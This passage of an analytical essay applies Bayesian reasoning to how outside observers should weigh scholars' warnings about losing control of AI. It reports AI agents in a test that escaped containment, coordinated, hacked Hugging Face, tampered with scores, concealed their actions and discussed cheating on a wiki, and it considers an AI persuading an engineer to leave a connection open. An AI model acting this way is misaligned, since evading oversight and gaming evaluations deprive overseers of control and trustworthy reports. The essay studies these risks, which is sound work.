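Funding can mislead readers about how common a view is just by changing who writes. Suppose 20 of 100 analysts are worried about loss of control and 80 are not. If one in ten of each group writes about it, readers will see 2 worried articles and 8 unworried ones. If a foundation then offers grants to the worried analysts and half of them write, readers will see 10 worried articles and 8 unworried ones. Most authors are now worried, though nobody has changed their mind and four in five analysts are still unworried. The worried authors may have excellent reasons, which readers should weigh, but readers should not treat the number of worried authors as a poll of analysts. The same caution applies to think tanks that take money from companies that want fewer rules on AI.

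Funders can provide information as well as money. Before a meeting on AI and cyber risk, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) sent participants three papers. One of its own staff wrote two of them. The third was by Hamza Chaudry, who leads AI and national security work at the Future of Life Institute, the federation's partner in the project. This isn't improper, and Chaudry's paper may be the best of the three. But experts who have read the same three papers will tend to make the same mistakes. An organiser could find out how much this matters by asking participants for their estimates in advance, sending Chaudry's paper to a random half of them, and then asking everyone again.

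### Events instead of forecasts

Until the summer of 2026, evidence on misaligned AI came mainly from laboratory tests and forecasts. In July, an incident outside the laboratory became public. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found ways to communicate with one another, divided up the work, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some tried to interfere with their scores, and others looked for ways to conceal what they had done.

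Nobody has to trust Hinton's forecasts, or anyone else's, to learn from this. But the observer does have to ask who reported it. The evidence came from at least four places:

- Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach and reported it to the FBI.
- OpenAI gave its own account, and in September disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.
- Redwood Research and METR, two non-profit groups that study AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's request and published their findings in August.
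- Another team of researchers found that a different group of OpenAI agents had been loose on the internet since May and had used an abandoned German programming wiki to discuss how to cheat on tests.

Infobae's *Esto es realmente grave* (2026), the Spanish version of a New York Times opinion column, describes the last team as independent. Its discovery and Hugging Face's report are the most valuable evidence for an observer who distrusts the companies, because OpenAI controlled neither. Redwood and METR were outsiders, but they belong to the community that already worried about misalignment, and they depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI's account is credible where it embarrasses the company, but less credible where it makes the agents sound formidable, given Mueller's point about firms exaggerating the power of their products.

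People who agree on these facts still disagree about what they mean. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said in the column that the model "definitely" knew it was not supposed to hack Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent had not gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, and it did so by cheating.

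Both could be right. The agents pursued something close to the goal their developers had set, but by means the developers had forbidden, like the agent in the racing game that went in circles for points. By the usual definition this is misalignment, since the developers wanted a fair test result and not just a high score. It is not a loss of control in the sense Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI then acted to contain the agents and people could still regain control. But the researchers who found the wiki think there may be similar cases that nobody has noticed, and people can't shut down agents they don't know about.

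The incidents are thus stronger evidence that capable systems will do things their makers forbid than that people will be unable to stop them. They also fit Danzig's prediction well, because a complex system met an unexpected situation, its safeguards were weaker than its builders thought, and others suffered the consequences. Danzig wrote about the military, not companies, but anyone who took him seriously in 2018 would have been less surprised in 2026 than someone who trusted developers to keep their tests contained.

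### What security writers made of the incidents

Writers on security published on the incidents within weeks, and most interpreted them through their own specialities. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, appeared on 24 August, shortly before the outside investigators reported. Mehta concluded that the episode exposed deep flaws in the companies' cybersecurity and in government oversight of AI. In November, Csernatoni (2026) wrote in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* that advanced systems were beginning to test the limits of human oversight. She warned against describing these systems as if they were people, and was equally concerned that the companies still had considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

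Work from the Institute for Security and Technology allows a comparison over time. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), Tkeshelashvili and colleagues called loss of control "a hypothetical state" in which operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does. Verma, one of those colleagues, returned to the subject in December with *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), which starts from the fact that agents had reached real systems that summer. She argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain a loss of control they have not detected. The February paper was already about warning signs, but by December she could point to actual failures.

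Mehta, Csernatoni and Verma write mostly about how companies and governments manage AI, which falls mainly under the political premise, and their judgments there may well be their own. Some commentators still relied on a familiar authority for the technical premise. In July, Gardels wrote in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the incident had turned a theoretical worry into a real one. He edits the magazine *Noema* and is not a security scholar. He took his interpretation from a podcast with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, including the idea of a threshold beyond which a system will achieve its objectives whatever people want.

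The incidents could make scholars less dependent on famous names without making the scholars' errors less correlated. Everyone now reads the same few accounts of the incidents, so if the METR and Redwood report is wrong about why the agents acted as they did, everyone who relied on it will be wrong too.

The order of events is clearer than in 2023. Hugging Face announced its breach in July, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not all calling for a slower pace until September. Mehta published between the two, so he cannot have been following those calls. Scholars' writing from October is harder to interpret because the breach and the executives' reaction to it were both well known by then.

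### Asking the same people again

The IST survey of national security professionals closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Almost none of the 111 respondents could have known about it when they gave a median probability of 33 per cent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. If IST asked them the same questions again, it could see how much the events had changed their answers.

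IST would measure change much more precisely by asking the same people again than by surveying a new sample. The first answers were widely spread, so suppose their standard deviation was 32 points. With two separate groups of 111, the averages could easily differ by up to about 8 points by chance. If the same people answered twice, and those who gave high answers the first time mostly did so again (a correlation of 0.8, say), a change of only 4 points would stand out. Some respondents will drop out, and IST would then have to compare the rest with their own earlier answers, not the whole group's.

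The pattern of changes could also help distinguish people who weighed the evidence from people who followed an expert. The table shows how three respondents who first answered 15, 33 and 75 per cent would change their estimates if they treated the incidents as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and how they would change them if they moved halfway to a well-known scientist's estimate of 50 per cent.

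| First answer | After weighing the evidence | After moving towards the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 26 | 33 |
| 33 per cent | 50 | 42 |
| 75 per cent | 86 | 63 |

Evidence for a claim should raise everyone's estimate, including the highest, whereas deference pulls estimates together and so makes the most worried respondents less worried. Real answers would be less clear-cut, because people will disagree about how much the incidents show. But if the highest estimates fell while the lowest rose, that would be hard to explain as a response to the incidents alone.

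IST would need to word its question carefully. Its report does not mention whether control could be regained, and some respondents may now feel that AI has already operated outside human control, which would make the right answer 100 per cent. IST could keep the old question for comparison and add one specifying that control could not be regained. It should also ask what changed people's minds, because by the time they answer again they will have read about the executives' warnings as well as the incidents. A question about a danger that the incidents hardly touched, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus, would help separate these influences. If estimates of that danger had risen just as much, respondents would probably be reacting to the general alarm.

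Nothing similar is possible for IR professors as a group. The TRIP polls did not ask them about loss of control before July 2026, so even a perfect survey now would show only what they think after the incidents.

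## How far an outside observer should update

Nobody has measured how far IR scholars' views on loss of control depend on those of computer scientists, so an outside observer has to make her own estimates from what the scholars have written. The illustrative figures below show how much each of her judgments affects the answer.

Suppose the observer starts with the figures used at the outset. She gives the technical premise 20 per cent and the political premise 50 per cent if the technical one is true, which makes a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The 20 per cent already takes into account the warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the AI executives.

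### What the scholars' work on politics adds

She now reads the scholars on arms inspections, delegation and accidents, and judges their findings twice as likely if the political premise is true as if it is false. Her odds on that premise rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent. If the scholars tell her nothing about the machines, her probability for the technical premise stays at 20 per cent, and her probability of losing control rises to about 13 per cent. A likelihood ratio of 100 instead of 2 would raise it to only 19.8 per cent, because it cannot exceed the probability of the technical premise.

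The ratio of 2 should cover only what the scholars add to what she already knew. The pause letter had also complained of an "out-of-control race", so a scholar who repeats that adds nothing. Vaynman and Volpe add an explanation of why inspectors would struggle to check AI, which was not in the letter. The size of the update also depends on her starting point. If she already thought governments were 90 per cent likely to fail, her estimate of the chance of losing control would rise only from 18 to 19 per cent, so the scholars have least to offer people who are already cynical about governments.

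Some of this political evidence does affect the technical premise, because developers in a race may take less care. Perhaps the observer thinks the technical premise has a 30 per cent chance of being true if developers race carelessly and a 15 per cent chance if they take their time. If she gives a careless race one chance in three, her overall probability for the premise is 20 per cent. If the scholars persuade her that a careless race is as likely as not, that probability rises to 22.5 per cent, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.16. She might raise the ratio to 1.2 to credit scholars who checked their sources before trusting them. That would put the technical premise at 23 per cent and loss of control at about 15 per cent.

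### Ten endorsements counted as ten

Another observer starts with the same figures and reads ten scholars who endorse the technical premise. She treats their endorsements as independent and gives each a likelihood ratio of 2, so her odds go from 1:4 to 1,024:4, and her probability for the technical premise alone rises from 20 to 99.6 per cent. Even a ratio of 1.2 for each would raise it too far, to 61 per cent.

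The table shows the probability of losing control for several pairs of ratios, always starting from 20 and 50 per cent.

| Ratio on the technical premise | Political ratio 0.5 | Political ratio 1 | Political ratio 2 | Political ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 8% | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 11% | 17% | 22% | 28% |
| 1,024 | 33% | 50% | 66% | 83% |

In the top row, a tenfold change in the political ratio moves the result by ten percentage points. With the political ratio at 2, doubling the technical ratio from 1 to 2 moves it by nine. So a rough estimate of how much the scholars know about governments is enough, but the observer needs to judge more carefully whether they know anything about AI systems.

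### The scholars who doubt it

So far the observer has counted mostly scholars who are worried. Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, rejects the prospect of AGI outright. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance that it will appear by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero".

Part of his case is about motive, since AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI and the safety rules some of them favour would also burden smaller competitors. The observer should already have allowed for this when she settled on 20 per cent. The argument also applies poorly to Hinton, who left his job at Google to speak freely.

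Lindsay also finds contradictions in the last book by Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, in which they predict both that leaders will be unable to trust even their most solid intelligence and that machines will kill people with little uncertainty. If he has read it correctly, the book is a poor guide to AI, but a bad argument for AGI doesn't change how likely AGI is.

Lindsay's deepest reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that today's language models still cannot make real moral or institutional commitments. They can sense, predict and shoot, but the judgment that directs them, including goals and values, remains human. This argument is relevant to the technical premise and doesn't rely on the 2023 signatories, but it may not weaken the premise as he intends.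 The agent that circled a racecourse collecting points didn't care about anything either, and it still didn't do what its designers wanted. Lindsay also rejects the idea of a single system that exceeds people in every area, but the technical premise doesn't require one, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to be better than people at everything.

Still, he might lead the observer to assign a 10 per cent chance to a possibility she had not considered, that machines without commitments will never be capable enough to escape human control. That would lower her probability for the technical premise from 20 to 18 per cent. Apart from this argument, his dissent should count for little. He writes that the excitement about AGI makes him suspicious, and Barnett's test applies to doubters as well as believers. If the observer could have predicted that he would reject a heavily promoted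 technology, his rejection gives her no new evidence.

Other scholars doubt that AGI would be decisive. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that it would add to the existing security landscape and probably develop like earlier innovations that do not work by physical force. She suggests learning from how states managed, or failed, to control other information technologies. If AGI brings no sudden dominance, states have less reason to cut corners to get it first, and the political premise becomes less likely. But her comparison includes failures of control, so it is only partly reassuring.

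Weisiger addresses persuasion, the escape route that neither Fearon nor RAND's researchers could rule out. He denies that any perfect message could lead officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and he expects people who suspect machine propaganda to resist harder. This is a political scientist's judgment about people, and it is useful. But an AI trying to get an engineer to leave a connection open would not have to persuade him to act against his core interests, because it might only have to convince him that the request was routine.

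The same goes for inspection. In Perry World House and RAND's volume, Brundage suggests that accounting for computing power could help check an agreement, alongside special-purpose hardware and direct analysis of the software. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, so a company that can show how it used nearly all its capacity has little left for a forbidden project. He concedes that outside signs alone probably won't reveal what a data centre is doing, and that past arms agreements took years to negotiate. The observer should count this as a partial answer to Vaynman and Volpe.

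Her ratio of 2 on the political premise can already account for all this. The work on inspections, delegation and accidents might justify a ratio of 3 and the reassuring work a ratio of 2/3, which multiply to 2 if the two bodies of work are independent. The 2/3 may give the reassuring work too much weight, because Weisiger's conclusion helps only if leaders believe it, and the US Department of Defense wrote in January 2026 that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. But raising the 2/3 to 0.9 would add only about one percentage point to the total. On the technical premise, Lindsay's argument almost cancels the ratio of 1.2, leaving that premise at 21 per cent and loss of control at about 14 per cent.

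### Abstaining and staying silent

Fearon and Weisiger both declined to judge whether such machines will exist. A CNAS (2026) report on AGI and the rivalry between the United States and China assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or exists, "instead of making a technological judgment". That assumption is neither a forecast of AGI nor an expression of doubt about it. If a writer would have abstained whether the technical premise was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer should not update.

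Mistaking abstention for rejection distorts an estimate as much as counting copied opinions as independent evidence. In the earlier example, an assessor who declined to endorse the premise had a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. An observer who applied that ratio to five scholars who had never examined the premise, and treated them as independent, would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

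Most scholars have written nothing on the subject. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) explains when such silence counts as evidence. He argues that absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever somebody looked for evidence that was more likely to turn up if the claim was true. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is a reason to think that no bear came. There is no such reason if nobody went outside to look, or if a friend staying at the cabin covers up any tracks he sees.

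RAND's researchers searched for a way that AI could use nuclear weapons to kill everyone, and their failure to find one is evidence against that route. Vaynman and Volpe did not look for misaligned AI, so its absence from their paper is not evidence about the risk. Before 2023, scholars across the field who found evidence of the risk may have kept quiet for fear of sounding like science fiction writers.

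We can't infer that the danger is unreal from the fact that only a handful of the 5,000 or so IR academics in the United States have warned of it, because nobody knows how many have looked. Assume the usual probabilities that a scholar who studies the technical premise will endorse it in print, 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If 100 scholars had endorsed it, that is the number we would expect if 167 had studied it and it was true, or if 333 had studied it and it was false. The silence of the other 4,900 can't help us decide between these, because almost all of them would have been silent in either case.

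A person's silence is stronger evidence when she had a reason to speak. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* explains such silences as a conflict between what someone would like an audience to believe and constraints such as the need to be accurate. Consider an analyst with a grant to study loss of control, who would gain readers and perhaps another grant by finding the danger serious. Suppose she would publish a warning with probability 0.8 if the technical premise is true and 0.4 if it is false. If she studies the experiments for a year and publishes no warning, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6, and an observer who gave the premise a 20 per cent chance should lower that to about 8 per cent. A funder could therefore help outsiders learn from its grants by listing the studies it paid for that produced no warning. A sceptical professor with no grant has much less reason to write either way, so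 his silence is weaker evidence.

### Whether the discount is too harsh

This may seem unfair to the scholars, since scientists get nearly all their beliefs from other scientists. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher John Hardwig's remark that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". An archaeologist who dates a bone by radiocarbon takes the rate of decay from physicists, and nobody trusts the date less because of it.

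The archaeologist's trust is reasonable, and so is an IR scholar's trust in Hinton, but reasonable trust does not by itself add evidence. If a thousand archaeologists looked up the decay rate, they would not add any new measurements of it.

The comparison shows that the objection is partly right. Archaeologists also use radiocarbon dating on objects whose age they know from other records, and conflicts with Egyptian chronology helped to show that early radiocarbon dates needed correcting. People who apply a borrowed belief may discover that it is wrong, so their continued acceptance of it is some evidence for it. IR scholars seldom use the technical premise in a way that could expose an error. For example, an exercise in which officials respond to rogue AI runs equally well whether or not such an AI is possible.

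The discount only stops the observer from counting Hinton's and Bengio's warnings a second time when a scholar repeats them, so it does not lower her probability below 20 per cent.

Discounting all IR scholars alike would be a mistake, and potentially a large one. If ten scholars really had assessed the premise, each with a ratio of 2, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 1.8 independent opinions. She should then move from 20 per cent to 47 per cent. So she should settle on 1.2 only because of what the scholars wrote, not because they teach political science. Among the writers who accept the technical premise in the texts described earlier, Brundage gives reasons of his own, but he came from OpenAI. *Off Target* weighs the experiments seriously, but she could have learned most of what it reports from the companies' own publications. The discount should not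 apply to an IR scholar who had gone through the same experiments and found something the companies missed.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

A more radical objection applies to the whole calculation. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that when you recognise somebody as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons instead of joining them. You still have your reasons, but you no longer weigh them, just as you stop at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how much of a hurry you are in. On this view, the observer should find out who the authority is and adopt that person's belief instead of adjusting 20 per cent by 1.2.

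Raz defends this by arguing that weighing makes your record worse. Suppose the authority is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and you are right 60 per cent of the time. When you overrule him, you will usually be wrong, so you do best to always follow him.

Lackey replies that this shows at most that you should always end up agreeing with him, which you can do without setting your own reasons aside. A calculation supports her. If you start at even odds and your errors are unrelated to his, then when you disagree the odds are 4 to 1.5 in his favour, and you should follow him with 73 per cent confidence. When you agree, you should be 86 per cent confident. Overall you are right 80 per cent of the time, just as you would be if you had replaced your own reasons with his judgement, but then you would be 80 per cent confident in both cases and wouldn't know which of your beliefs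 were safer. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also finds the view especially hard to accept when the person already shares the authority's belief.

Zagzebski's rule does have the advantage of preventing double counting, because you replace your own reasons instead of adding the authority's view to them. If your reasons came from the authority, or from the same book he read, your agreement with him should not move you from 80 to 86. Someone who was alarmed by ChatGPT, and then heard that it had alarmed Hinton, could easily count ChatGPT as evidence twice. A person who weighs the authority's view alongside her own reasons has to notice the overlap, which many students in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment failed to do.

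But the rule doesn't tell her whom to believe when authorities disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do. Lackey points out that if each authority's belief replaces all your other reasons, you have no reasons left for choosing between them. No one is an authority on loss of control as a whole either, since it involves both neural networks and governments. The observer could take the probability of the technical premise from a computer scientist and that of the political premise from an IR scholar and multiply them, but she would need her own reasons for choosing those two people.

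An outsider also learns less from a scholar's agreement the more faithfully she follows the rule. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reason of this kind does not depend on what the authority believes. Had he believed the opposite, you would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. An IR scholar who treated Hinton this way would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, which makes her what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. An outsider could then learn only from her choice of Hinton as the authority.

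Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh what they say alongside other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. This section takes the same approach. One weakness is that readers could mistake clear explanation for knowledge of AI systems, since Lackey thinks we can recognise good advisers partly by how well they explain things. Politics professors who write for the public may well explain the dangers of AI more clearly than the people who build it.

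One of Lackey's own cases helps prevent this. Matilda, a cancer specialist, is off work when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, which she passes on to the patient. Matilda is an excellent doctor and knows that he has cancer, but she can't answer his questions about the scans. Lackey thinks an expert should be able to answer such questions before telling a patient something so flatly. The patient has good reason to believe Matilda, but he would be wrong to think she had given him a second opinion.
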